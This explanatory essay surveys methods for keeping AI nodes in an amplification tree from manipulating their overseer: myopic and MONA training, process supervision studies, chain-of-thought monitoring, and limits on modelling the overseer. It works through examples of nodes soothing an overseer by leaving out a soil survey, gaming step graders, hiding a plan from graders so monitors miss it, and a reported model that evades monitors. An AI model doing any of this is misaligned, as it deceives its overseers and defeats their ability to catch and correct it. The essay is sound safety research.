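r(s, a, s′) = A(s, a) − γ maxₐ′ A(s′, a′)

An agent that maximizes the long-run total of this reward assigns each action a value of exactly A, so it chooses the actions with the highest approval, as a myopic agent would.

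To apply the conversion to the two summaries, let γ be 1 and suppose the highest approval available at the second step is 0.6 after the balanced summary and 0.9 after the slanted one. The balanced summary then earns 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and the slanted one earns 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2. Nothing follows the second step, so its reward is H's approval. The totals are 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 for the balanced summary and −0.2 + 0.9 = 0.7 for the slanted one, the same as the original approvals.

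The converted reward subtracts in advance any approval the node will gain from a more relaxed H. A designer writing this reward directly would have to know how much the slant relaxes H, which myopic training doesn't require H to know. One participant in the discussion objected that the equivalence on its own proves too much. It would imply that even an agent acting at random tends to seek resources and power, because some reward makes random behaviour optimal too. Ngo limited the argument to cases where the agent can't influence the training set-up, and granted that the converted signal would train an agent less efficiently, since the agent would have to work out again which actions deserved the credit.

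His second objection, which is harder to answer, is that myopic training need not produce myopic cognition, meaning reasoning that has no aim beyond the present step. If the trainers know the ideal reward, the best approval signal they could give for an action is its Q-value under that reward, which already accounts for everything the action leads to. An agent that can work out where its actions lead will do well under either myopic or non-myopic training, so both encourage planning.

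A node that predicts how useful H will find its summary, for instance, has to consider what H will do with it. The node might do this only to predict today's approval, or it might aim to get the tram line built and give answers H approves of so that H keeps listening. As long as its answers are the same under either goal, it earns the same rewards, and finding out which goal it has would require examining the trained model.

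Theorem 3.1 shows that training doesn't reward the second node for its aim, but the node could have picked up that aim elsewhere, so the theorem doesn't settle this either.

### Waiting to see how a step turns out

Ngo's third objection is that rating steps in advance is harder than judging results. The overseer has to predict how each step will work, whereas an overseer who can watch the results only has to recognize a good outcome, and the agent learns which of its actions led there. For example, it is much easier to write a program that detects a win at Go than to explain the merits of each move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Ngo also thinks it is easier to judge a speech after hearing the audience's reaction than from the draft.

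Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA has a drawback. They think MONA would have made it hard, perhaps impossible, to train AlphaGo to play its famous move 37, because the human experts who would have had to approve the move found it baffling. Filan, who follows computer Go, was less sure. He pointed out that Lee Sedol and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it, so a panel of top players with time to look ahead might have approved it. In 2025 the team did not recommend MONA for the systems then in use, because it might reduce performance and those systems still posed limited danger.

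Rohin Shah, who later became MONA's senior author, suggested in reply to Ngo that the overseer could address this problem by watching the whole episode and then rating each action separately. Ngo calls this semi-myopia. The training is still myopic, because only an action's own rating reinforces it, but the overseer gives that rating knowing how things turned out. If an assistant sends an email, for example, the overseer can wait for the reply before rating that action.

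Ngo pointed out that rating actions in hindsight gives up much of the protection against manipulation. If a series of actions misleads H into thinking that the result is excellent, H will look back and rate every action highly. Suppose H rates each summary after reading the recommendation, and the rating is halfway between H's first impression and the final rating. The balanced summary then gets (0.8 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.7 and the slanted one gets (0.7 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.8. Training therefore favours the slanted summary, even though the algorithm optimizes each step only for its own rating.

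Shah agreed that anyone worried about manipulation over several actions shouldn't let all of them happen before rating the first. For an agent that clicks through web pages, he later recommended letting the overseer see only the immediate result of each click. In an amplification tree, the immediate result of an answer is that H has read it, so even this limited exception would expose H to much of the answer's influence.

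### Persuasion through a forecast

An overseer who rates a step without seeing its outcome still has to predict that outcome, and Ngo thinks this leaves room for manipulation. He describes a model that writes a novel one paragraph at a time, planning a bestseller that is also propaganda for AI. To rate the first paragraph, the overseer predicts the rest of the book and is swayed by the propaganda in that prediction. The overseer then rates the paragraph slightly higher, which reinforces the plan.

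Supervisors could avoid this if their predictions were too vague to contain the propaganda, but Ngo doubts that such predictions would be good enough to train a capable agent. Someone supervising the building of a rocket one part at a time has to foresee which bolts the rocket will need months later. Engineering plans generally depend more on exact details than persuasion does, so a forecast detailed enough for the rocket is probably detailed enough to contain the propaganda too.

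Lindner concedes that a manipulative policy of this kind can be optimal under MONA, but replies that training is much less likely to find it. Ngo's story begins with a model that already has a manipulative plan, whereas training develops a model through small changes, each of which has to raise its rating. Filan thought small changes might be enough. He imagined an AI that develops chemicals and accidentally makes one that leaves him slightly woozy and well disposed. If he foresees approving the product and counts that in its favour, training will push the AI toward stronger versions of the chemical. In Lindner's view, the approval then includes outcome reward.

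Filan then noted that this kind of approval can fail when H foresees that a step will lead to a high rating but doesn't understand how the rating comes about. H is safe if H doesn't foresee the high rating, or if H foresees it and understands that it comes about in a bad way. Lindner thinks the dangerous case is uncommon, except with forecasters such as prediction markets.

It may be more common with persuasion than Lindner expects. H could correctly predict that a summary will lead to a smooth council meeting, and count this in the summary's favour, without realizing that the meeting will be smooth because nobody will ask about the survey.

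### Judging steps and designing rewards

Shah's defence of myopic training, which does not rest on the mathematics, is that people are better at judging steps than at designing rewards, and that small mistakes are less dangerous in approval than in a reward. A small error in a reward can make a disastrous plan optimal, because gaining resources or avoiding shutdown helps with almost any long-term objective. An overseer who rates steps would have to approve each of those moves. In a well-known experiment, a game-playing agent learned to drive a boat in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race, and a person rating each move would have stopped approving of the circling.

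Ngo replied with the example of an agent that collects berries. If the supervisor approves actions to the extent that they lead to more berries, gaining power will earn approval because it leads to more berries. The supervisor could refuse to approve this, but a designer who noticed the same problem could equally well add a penalty to the reward. Shah answered that a person watching an agent try to take over the world for the sake of berries would disapprove, whether or not anyone had thought of the problem beforehand.

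Shah conceded that myopic training probably doesn't produce myopic cognition in generally intelligent systems, and he doesn't count myopic cognition among the main benefits of such training. He also accepted that approval would be a serious handicap if people could specify the right reward. He doesn't expect myopic training to do much better than ordinary training when the agent is more capable than its overseer.

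Shah therefore relied on amplification to make the overseer more capable than the node under review. Such an overseer could recognize a good step without simply estimating its results, much as people often act on learned habits and rules. Ngo expected most ratings of a capable agent to be based on predicted consequences. By the end of their exchange, both agreed that this was the point they disagreed on, and Ngo said that the answer depends on what actually happens during amplification.

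Applied to persuasion, Shah's argument is strongest where a node would need several moves that H would recognize as bad. It is weaker against a pleasant phrase that leaves out a fact, because such a phrase works through H's small mistakes about which answers are good.

### Matching the overseer's answer

In approval-based amplification, H and the assistants rate M's answer. Hubinger's case for myopia starts instead from imitative amplification, where Amp(M), meaning H working with copies of M, writes its own answer to the question, and training moves M's answer closer to it. The score measures only the distance between the two answers.

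If Amp(M) writes, "The river crossing relies on a soil survey from 1987," and M answers, "Engineers have reviewed the river crossing," M loses points, even if H would have preferred M's answer. H writes the target without seeing M's answer, so the answer can't influence the target it is scored against. Hubinger compares this to an oracle scored only on answers that nobody reads. He considers imitation a counterexample to Ngo's novel-writing story because nobody judges M's answer by its consequences.

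M can still influence the targets it will later have to match, because H consults copies of M when writing them. Imitation therefore needs myopia, since a far-sighted imitator would gain by making H easier to predict. If M gives H useful answers, H's answers become richer and M has to predict both H and the effect of its own contributions, whereas if M gives blank answers, it only has to predict H working alone.

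Suppose, with invented numbers, that a useful answer gives M an error of 0.1 now and 0.3 on each of the next two questions, for a total of 0.7. A blank page gives an error of 0.3 now but only 0.05 on each of the next two, for a total of 0.4. A far-sighted imitator would return the blank page, while a myopic one would give the useful answer. Hubinger concludes that myopia makes imitative amplification more capable, although he agrees that it would be a large handicap in some other schemes.

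A far-sighted imitator could also use persuasion. If M convinced H that river crossings are never worth worrying about, H would give the same short answer to every question about them, and M could easily match it. Imitation removes the incentive to win H's approval, but doesn't by itself remove the incentive to change H.

Shah thought this argument depended on myopic cognition rather than myopic training. Hubinger largely accepts the distinction: he cares more about how the model reasons than about its training, and warns that a competitive model might only pretend to be myopic. Another participant in the discussion asked why training would select a model that tries to match H, who is pursuing some goal, over one that pursues the goal itself.

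Hubinger's reply to a similar point suggests a partial answer. A true imitator copies H's quirks, while a model that pursues the same goal has no reason to. The imitator should therefore fit the training data better if they contain enough of H's oddities and mistakes, but the two will fit about equally well if H's answers are close to ideal for the goal.

Imitation also copies any persuasion already in the answers. If H writes to convince a council, or habitually opens with reassurance, M will learn to do the same. In the discussion of Ngo's objections, Abram Demski made the more general point that copying a far-sighted system one step at a time gives much the same result as training one directly.

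Copying at least adds no reward for being more persuasive than the original, whereas approval-based training keeps pushing toward persuasiveness as long as more persuasive answers earn higher ratings. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) defends imitation more broadly, rejecting several arguments that a very advanced imitator of humans would threaten humanity with extinction. Even if that conclusion is right, an imitator could still be as persuasive as the people it learned from.

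Christiano has a different worry about imitation, which is that the amplified overseer may become so capable that M can't reproduce its answers, and M's closest attempt may be a poor answer. M might then learn the confident tone of a carefully checked answer without learning to do the checking. H would have good reason to trust that tone from Amp(M), but much less reason to trust it from M.

Approval allows M to do better than the overseer it learns from. Lindner says he often recognizes excellent research proposals that he wouldn't have thought of, and a model trained on his approval could learn to write them. Farquhar and colleagues prove a limited version of this for the case where the approval of each action is the total later reward that an expert would earn by taking over afterwards. Because the expert's own action is always among its options, a MONA agent that maximizes its objective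 perfectly then earns at least as much as the expert, whereas a perfect imitator earns only the same amount.

The guarantee covers the measured reward. If part of that reward comes from a persuadable H, the MONA agent may earn more of it than the expert by being more persuasive.

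## Supervising the reasoning inside a node

Approval and myopic training both act on a node's answer. Suppose two risk nodes both answer, "Engineers have reviewed the river crossing, and the design follows current standards." One read the engineers' report and never came across the survey. The other found the survey, noted that its date would alarm H, and left it out. H has no reason to rate the two answers differently.

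Under process-based supervision, H also reads the steps of reasoning behind an answer and gives feedback on them. H would mark down the step where the second node decided to drop the survey, and would tell the first node to look for the data behind the design. This is possible because language models can write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. The defence works only if the chain of thought is faithful, meaning it records the reasoning that produced the answer, and if H can tell a good step from a bad one.

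### Ought's argument

In *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes* (2022), Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought argue for supervising a system's reasoning. They place machine learning systems on a spectrum. At one end, developers train a whole system to produce results that score well. At the other, they break the task into parts that people understand and supervise the reasoning in each part. People already trust a lot of work because they understand how it was done. For example, engineers and astronomers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it.

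Someone deciding whether to take iron supplements can't easily wait and grade the decision by its outcome, but they can follow a good procedure. They can state the question precisely, search for papers, keep the well-run trials on people like themselves, and summarize what those trials found. A trainer can teach and check each step separately.

Stuhlmüller and Byun expect this approach to help most with forecasts, policy and research, where outcome data are expensive or impossible to gather. Training on outcomes works best where feedback is quick, as in their example of persuading people in short conversations. They also consider process-based systems safer, because a system that isn't trained on an outcome measure isn't rewarded for gaming one.

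An amplification tree already has much of the structure Stuhlmüller and Byun want, since each node answers a question that makes sense on its own. But training can change what a component does even if its label stays the same. They give the example of MuZero, a game-playing program with a component that looks like a model of the game. Training tunes all of MuZero's components together for reward, so this one need not represent the game in any way a person would recognize. Likewise, a node meant to report risks could learn to reassure H instead if it is trained on whether H approves the plan.

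Stuhlmüller and Byun admit that developers will feel pressure to do this, because training a system as a whole can almost always improve any single measure of its results. They suggest that a check could protect a process-based system by rejecting changes that blur the roles of its parts. One commenter asked why the system's maintainers, under pressure for results, would install that check. Stuhlmüller and Byun thought it was "up in the air" which approach would prevail, and noted that in vision and language, end-to-end systems had already beaten more structured ones.

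### Two studies of mathematics

Researchers first compared the two kinds of feedback on mathematics, where a program can check the final answer and people can check the steps. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on grade-school word problems. One version saw five worked examples and then learned from whether its final answers were right. Another learned to imitate full solutions written by people.

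Each version then produced 96 solutions per problem. The researchers took the most common answer or used a reward model, a second model trained to score solutions, to help choose one. Some reward models were trained on final answers and others on human marks for individual steps. Human raters also checked a sample of the solutions with correct answers for wrong steps.

| Trained on | Solution chosen by | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
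|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Reward model trained on outcomes | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Reward model trained on outcomes | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Training on final answers gave nearly as many correct answers with far less human work, but more of those answers came from bad reasoning. One solution to a problem about face masks contained the line "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day" and still reached the right total. The figures in the last column are noisy. The 19.8 per cent figure, for example, would be 7.9 per cent if an error counted only when both raters saw it, and 31.7 per cent if it counted when either rater saw it.

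The reward models trained on outcomes also learned to assess steps. Their predictions agreed with the human marks on steps 85 per cent of the time, but with the final-answer labels they were trained on only 77 per cent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a bad step was easier to learn than working out the answer. They warn that this may not carry over to other subjects. In mathematics a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, but elsewhere bad behaviour can improve the score, as when manipulation raises the satisfaction users report.

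Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) made the same comparison with GPT-4 and harder problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. People marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. A reward model trained on these marks estimated the probability that each step was right and multiplied the estimates to score the whole solution. Choosing among many solutions to each of 500 test problems, it picked a correct one 78.2 per cent of the time. It did better than both majority voting and a reward model trained on outcomes, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it scored 72.9 per cent, against 63.8 for the outcome-trained model and 61.3 for majority voting.

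The two large reward models had learned from different data, so Lightman and colleagues also trained smaller ones on identical solutions, which the large step-trained model labelled. The models trained with feedback on steps again performed better, at every amount of data. They concluded that process supervision has a negative alignment tax, meaning that the safer method also performs better, though they didn't know whether this would hold outside mathematics.

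The study is less informative about persuasion because Lightman and colleagues trained only the reward models, not the model that wrote the solutions, so no model was being trained to get the grader's approval. Lightman's labellers also knew the correct final answer, and Uesato's had a full reference solution, whereas nobody can give H the right answer to a question about a tram line.

Labellers in the 2023 study could also mark a subtly misleading step as neutral, and the best way of scoring solutions counted neutral steps as good. That does little harm when the aim is to find the right number, but in an answer written for H, a true yet subtly misleading step may be enough to persuade H.

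### Arguments made of plausible steps

H's position is closer to that of the judges in Ought's 2020 experiment with film reviews, who each saw one step of an argument and nothing else. Judging the steps helped. When participants saw only the claims, they guessed correctly for 20 of 51, no better than chance. After Ought pooled the judgments, giving sceptical judges more weight, nine arguments for false claims and one for a true claim had a step rated below 25 per cent.

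But the judges tended to believe what they read. They disagreed widely, yet the average rating was above 50 per cent for most steps, even when the expert had invented a false claim. Arguments with a layer of subclaims were not clearly easier to judge than arguments with only quotations.

One expert claimed that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The evidence was two quotations in which the reviewer called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but the remarks that made this clear were scattered through the review and hard to fit into a 200-character rebuttal. Ought describes such cases with two probabilities, where S is the claim, q the quotation and t the full text:

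P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1

A judge who sees only q and gives the claim 60 per cent has reasoned correctly. The fault lies in the expert's choice of q, and the judge can't see what else the expert could have chosen. Similarly, a risk node could write that engineers reviewed the crossing, that the design follows current standards, and that crossings built to those standards rarely fail. Each step might deserve a high rating even though none mentions the survey.

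Small doubts can also add up without any single step looking weak. If judges give each of ten steps a 90 per cent chance of being valid, all ten pass Ought's test. But if the doubts are independent, the chance that every step is valid is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. Multiplying the ratings, as Lightman and colleagues did, accounts for this accumulated doubt. However, an honest ten-step argument that leaves judges equally unsure also scores 35 per cent, so a node trained on the product would gain by taking fewer, larger steps, which are harder to check.

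Ought proposed simpler steps, larger trees and rebuttals in the critic's own words, but had not yet tried them. Stricter judging would mean rejecting more true claims, and the judges had already rejected 12 of the 24. In half of those cases, the evidence was too indirect or ambiguous to make a convincing small tree. A tree can instead use one node to find what an argument leaves out, but that node would need the source material as well as the steps.

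### The thinking between the written steps

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raises a different objection in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* (2023). He analyses a version described by the writer Holden Karnofsky rather than Ought's. In Karnofsky's version, an AI thinks for a while without access to the outside world and then proposes a step, and people audit a random sample of the proposals. Byrnes later identified this version with MONA.

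The AI may think for five hours before it proposes sending an email, and nobody has to read its thoughts. Byrnes's first reaction was that calling this process-based was "almost a shell game", because each step in the printed process is itself the outcome of thinking that nobody supervises. The objection also applies to a written chain of thought, though on a smaller scale, because a network computes every sentence through operations that don't appear in the text. Ought's answer was to limit how much computation goes unsupervised. Byrnes is open to that, but doubts that an AI restricted in this way could do much useful work.

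Byrnes agrees that Karnofsky's scheme would keep training from gradually reinforcing attempts to gain power in the outside world. But the AI could still gain by making its present step look better than it is, and he expects its explanations to become more elaborate, then subtly manipulative, and finally false wherever auditors can't check them. He accepts Karnofsky's view that this alone won't lead to an AI that escapes human control. That may be right, but in an amplification tree such explanations would still leave H misinformed.

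Byrnes also thinks that very capable systems would lose a lot of ability under this kind of supervision. Suppose an AI designing an aeroplane proposes asking a supplier what temperature it tempers its bolts at. To reward good proposals, the auditor would have to recognize this one as useful among perhaps a million that sound similar, without the knowledge the AI has built up during the project. In another example, an AI asks to buy a laser safety standard for $225, saying it is unsure of a rule. The auditor can't tell whether it is unsure, and training rewards the AI for claiming whatever uncertainty makes the purchase look sensible.

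Nodes in an amplification tree might suffer less from the first difficulty, because each starts with a question rather than months of work on a project, but they would still face the second. Byrnes accepts that supervising reasoning might not reduce the performance of 2023 systems and might even improve it, which fits Lightman's result. He also says his argument assumes that future AI will be built differently from language models.

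### Training on answers a program can check

From late 2024, developers increasingly trained reasoning models with reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program could check. They rewarded whatever reasoning led to a correct answer, and process supervision did not become the main way to train these models.

Later papers describe several drawbacks of step grading. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that human marks are reliable but expensive and hard to collect at scale. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) reports that models trained to grade steps typically did poorly on problems harder than those in the collections Uesato and Lightman used, and did worse than language models acting as critics. Lightman's experiment did not train a model directly on the step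 grader's scores. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained this way can learn to exploit the grader's systematic errors without reasoning any better.

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that a learned step grader can be gamed, a weakness that checkable answers had removed. The paper replaces the grader with program checks on each step, which are harder to game. But these checks need a precise rule for what a step should produce, and nobody has such a rule for whether a sentence about a soil survey misleads its reader. The paper also notes that when AI agents act in the world, it is often unclear whether a single action was correct, so researchers estimate this from the eventual outcome. Grading the risk node's reasoning this way would bring back the outcome reward.

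Another way to avoid paying for human marks is to train a model to check steps using outcomes alone. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, a model reasons through the steps of a solution, predicts whether the result is correct, and earns a reward if the prediction is right. Checking steps better makes the predictions more accurate, so training improves both. This argument holds only if the validity of the steps determines the outcome. That is true of a proof, but H can approve a plan reached by bad reasoning or reject one reached by good reasoning.

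Training on checkable answers also changed the reasoning. When only the answers are rewarded, training does not directly favour reasoning that people can follow. In the forum discussion of *OpenAI: Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models*, a reader quoted a passage in which a model had dropped common words, though people can still read it with some effort: "So we need implement analyze polynomial completely? Many details. Hard."

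### Hiding the reasoning from graders

A program can't check most of the answers a tree would give about a tram line, so a person or another model has to grade them. The trainers then have to decide whether the grader should see the reasoning.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an honest answer about the crossing scores 0.6 and a soothing one scores 0.8. A grader who sees the reasoning subtracts 0.3 whenever the node writes that it intends to calm H.

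| What the node does | Reward if the grader sees the reasoning | Reward if the grader sees only the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answers honestly | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Writes down its plan, then soothes | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Soothes without writing down the plan | 0.8 | 0.8 |

With the penalty, honesty earns more reward than openly planned soothing, but soothing without a written plan earns the most. Training may therefore remove the sentence about calming H without removing the behaviour. If the grader sees only the answer, the node gains nothing by leaving the plan out, and a monitor that plays no part in training can still find it. Hiding the reasoning from the grader preserves evidence that the trainers can use to discover that their rewards are wrong, but it doesn't make the node honest, since the soothing answer still earns more than an honest one.

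Mathematics differs here too, because a model that hides a wrong step still tends to get the answer wrong. Penalizing wrong steps therefore mostly encourages the model to get them right. But a node that plans to soothe H can hide the plan without making it any less effective.

OpenAI has changed its emphasis accordingly. In 2023 Lightman and colleagues recommended process supervision partly because it "directly rewards an aligned chain-of-thought". OpenAI's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis* (CoT stands for chain of thought) explains that the company avoids penalizing misaligned reasoning during reinforcement learning, so that monitors can still detect it. The company found that graders had accidentally seen the reasoning during a limited part of some released models' training. It corrected the rewards and found no clear evidence that the models had become harder to monitor. *A review of “Investigating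 the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. Because the grading was limited and unintended, these findings give little assurance about a tree that grades its nodes' reasoning throughout training.

Developers who follow this policy give up part of what Stuhlmüller and Byun wanted, because they don't directly reward a node for better reasoning. They can still read the reasoning and change the task or the grader when they find something wrong. Even this puts some pressure on the reasoning. Developers who keep adjusting the training until the monitor stops flagging problems may select a model whose reasoning the monitor can't read.

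### How readable the reasoning stays

The faithfulness of a chain of thought is hard to measure because researchers would need to know the reasoning that produced the answer. Uesato and colleagues cautioned in 2022 that most of that reasoning may happen inside the network and never be written down. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* uses a more practical measure, monitorability, which it defines as how well a monitor can predict properties of an agent's behaviour, such as whether the agent is deceiving someone. An incomplete account of the reasoning can still be useful by this standard.

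The early results were encouraging. OpenAI found that models that think for longer tend to be easier to monitor, and that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not appear to reduce monitorability much on average. Monitorability did decline on some tasks that required little reasoning, where the chains of thought became shorter during training. At the same capability, a smaller model that reasons for longer can be easier to monitor than a larger one that reasons briefly, but it needs more computation. A tree could use small models that reason at length as its nodes, in exchange for this extra computation.

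OpenAI also tested whether models could control what their reasoning looks like, and reported the results in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. If a model can't easily shape its reasoning, it will have trouble writing reasoning for show.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, weakened both findings. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's system card as describing "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". Astra scored 60.9 per cent on OpenAI's measure of control over the chain of thought, up from 16.1 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the trade publication Forkast. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra is less likely to write down incriminating information and can sometimes evade the company's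 monitors when testers push it to. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* notes that OpenAI researchers co-authored a 2025 paper calling this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile".

OpenAI stresses that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It also considers Astra better aligned than Sol, citing a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But if the system that raised those flags relied on the models' reasoning, Astra could have received fewer flags partly because its reasoning is harder to read.

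These results make the written reasoning of a node built on Astra weaker evidence that the node hasn't persuaded H, though none of them shows that such a node would persuade H more often. They also make the reasoning riskier to grade, because a model with more control over its chain of thought can more easily learn to write the steps a grader rewards. OpenAI still describes keeping the chain of thought monitorable as a core research goal, but it now says developers also need ways to audit a model's alignment without relying on the chain of thought.

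## Keeping nodes from modelling the overseer

Approval, myopic training and feedback on reasoning all leave a node's knowledge of H intact. But a node that can't predict how H will react to an argument can't tailor the argument to H, for example by deliberately choosing a soothing sentence.

Designers could train nodes only on subjects that don't involve people, or send them questions too small to reveal who is asking and why. They could also leave a node's knowledge alone and give it an objective that ignores its influence on H. A fourth proposal is to try to remove a model's knowledge about people, or prevent the model from learning it.

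### Nodes that know only engineering

*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a hypothetical AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. Its developers test it on made-up city data, and the designs look sensible and come with good arguments. Kumar and Garrabrant think the developers should trust this result more if the AI doesn't model people. An AI that knows about transit but not about people has few ways to make a bad design look good. If it also knows what people approve of, its designs may look good for that reason, and the developers can't easily tell because they judge the designs by whether they approve of them.

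The developers then lose what Kumar and Garrabrant call an independent audit. Similarly, an exam is a less reliable test of what students know if they prepared by studying past papers.

Suppose 20 of 100 possible designs are good, and reviewers like 80 per cent of the good ones. If the AI knows only transit, reviewers might like 10 per cent of the bad ones. They would then like 16 good designs and 8 bad ones, so two thirds of the designs they like would be good. If the AI can make bad designs look good enough that reviewers like 60 per cent of them, reviewers would like 16 good designs and 48 bad ones, and only a quarter of the designs they like would be good.

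Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about bugs. A system with an accurate model of people is already close to one that uses the model to manipulate them, so a small mistake by its developers could make it manipulative.

Hubinger analyses a proposal of this kind called STEM AI, in which developers train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They use transparency tools, which examine a model's inner workings, to check that it isn't modelling anything else. In the tram example, a node like this could calculate the load on a riverbed without modelling a city council. Hubinger points out that the restriction isn't quite enough, because a model limited to permitted subjects could still build another model that isn't.

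Most of the questions in the tree are about people, which is a bigger difficulty. Someone has to work out whom the transit line would serve, and Kumar and Garrabrant concede that it is hard even to specify a transit problem without modelling the passengers. They add that abstract puzzles contain some information about the people who set them, and they list amplification among the approaches that have human modelling built in. STEM AI also couldn't help with research on aligning other AI systems. Hubinger considers this a serious drawback because STEM AI could speed up technology without making later AI any safer.

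A node can be selected for pleasing people even if it knows nothing about them. If H rejects designs that look flawed and the engineers then adjust the system, the process favours designs whose flaws H misses. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this selection pressure to be weaker than on a system that models people directly. But an amplification tree repeats the selection every round, so the pressure may build up.

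Keeping nodes ignorant of H also conflicts with supervising their reasoning. If H rates a node's thoughts, the node has to learn something about H to earn good ratings. Designers may have to choose between the two defences, at least for the same node.

### Questions too small to reveal who is asking

Christiano's *Universality and security amplification* defines an attack as a series of messages that makes an agent stop cooperating. A clever argument that would turn one person against the group would also turn ten copies of that person, so adding copies doesn't help. To amplify security, Christiano would split each message until no copy sees enough of it to be affected.

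A node might then receive the question "Is [x] older than [y]?", where x and y point to material that other nodes hold. It can answer by asking those nodes for the two dates, without knowing that x is a soil survey, that there is a tram line, or that H would like to approve it.

Christiano measures the complexity of a question Q by how rarely someone would come up with it when choosing questions at random. If μ(Q) is the probability of choosing Q, its complexity is

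k(Q) = −log μ(Q)

A question that turns up once in 1,024 draws has a complexity of 10 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 1,024. Let k⁰ be the complexity below which the tree no longer splits questions, and kᴬ the complexity of the simplest attack on one person. If kᴬ is greater than k⁰, the tree can split every dangerous question into pieces too simple to contain an attack. Christiano hopes to repeat this with groups in place of individuals, so that the simplest attack becomes more complex each time.

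For this to work, a subquestion has to be simpler than the question it came from. Consider "When did [a] happen?" Somebody might ask it to find out whether a caused the Great Depression, or whether a was a consequence of the Spanish flu. Christiano assumes that half of all random questions arise as subquestions of other random questions. If each question has N subquestions, then

μ(Q′) > Σ μ(Qᵢ) / 2N

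where the sum covers every question Qᵢ that could have led to Q′. The subquestion is simpler than the original as long as the original makes up no more than 1/2N of that sum. With 16 subquestions per question, this is 1/32, so someone who saw the subquestion would have at most about a 3 per cent chance of guessing where it came from. Each subquestion has to discard about five bits of information about the original.

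A node that can't tell which question it is helping to answer will have trouble tailoring its reply to the person who asked. Christiano wants this loss of information mainly to stop attacks from reaching the nodes, but it also limits what they know about H.

To gauge how complex the simplest attack is, Christiano estimates that ten people could write two million test questions in a year, and that they would find attacks at least ten times as efficiently as by choosing questions at random. He would feel fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random questions (about 27 bits) contain no attack on a careful, well-briefed overseer, but would not feel safe assuming this for 10³⁰ (about 100 bits).

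These guesses are about arguments that would make a careful person sabotage a group. Persuading H to overlook an old survey is much easier. "Engineers have reviewed the river crossing" is short and ordinary, and a report could easily contain it by chance. Training also searches for answers that earn reward, so it could find an effective one much sooner than random sampling would. Christiano thinks protecting an overseer from the model it is training still requires informed oversight, and he doesn't present security amplification as a way to do this. He also came to think that splitting messages this way can't work on its own.

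The method also makes the tree less capable. If no node is allowed to see a whole French sentence, the tree translates badly, and after enough splitting it may have no knowledge of French and suggest using a dictionary instead. Christiano accepts this loss. He describes the result as an "impoverished overseer" that can respond only to the billion most common queries, and hopes that enough of these responses together could still support sophisticated reasoning.

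### Helping someone without knowing them

The same loss leads Wei Dai to doubt that a tree can split up requests and stay helpful. *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* compares knowing how to help someone with knowing how to translate, because people can't inspect most of either kind of knowledge.

When he tries to help a person and keep them in control, he models that person using everything he knows about them and about people in general. He uses the model to interpret the request, then looks for a response that balances the request against the person's values and, above all, keeps them in control. He couldn't write down how he does most of this, so he couldn't easily split it into small questions for nodes that see only fragments.

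A node without a model of the overseer takes requests literally and may not realize it, just as people with a shallow grasp of a language often miss ambiguity in a sentence. Suppose the overseer, H, asks a node to list the dangers of the river crossing. A node that knows H is deciding whether to spend public money would mention that the old survey could double the cost. A literal node might list only flooding and ship collisions. H would then never hear about the survey, even though the node wasn't trying to calm H.

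Wei Dai considers a way around this, in which the tree could start with literal-minded nodes and, once it is large enough, learn about people from books, recordings and conversations. He objects that the nodes would then contribute little, so developers might as well train a model on those sources directly. Learning from people also brings back the original dilemma. If the tree asks people large questions with plenty of context, it may corrupt them and learn from the corrupted answers, but small questions won't bring out what they know. He concludes that corrigibility can't be learned safely, at least not in any way that is clear to him.

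Christiano replies that this standard is too high. He calls a system corrigible if it helps as well as it can, however unskilled it is. So an AI that hacks a bank to make money for a user, not knowing that the user would object, is incompetent rather than incorrigible, unless it hides the hack to avoid being corrected. He wants to start from a core, a basic set of abilities that avoids incorrigible behaviour and, as it is amplified, gets better at modelling the user, detecting ambiguity and balancing the value of more information against safety. He isn't optimistic about finding a core that is already good at these things.

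Wei Dai also asked why the tree should use people at all. He argued that if they can learn to model a user while seeing only tiny inputs, they are acting as "human transistors", and engineers could program the same steps into a computer. Christiano answered that a program might work but be impossibly slow, in which case amplification could make it practical. He also thinks people can do much more with small inputs than hand-written code can. He agreed that a small core couldn't reliably detect ambiguities, and called the objection reasonable but not decisive.

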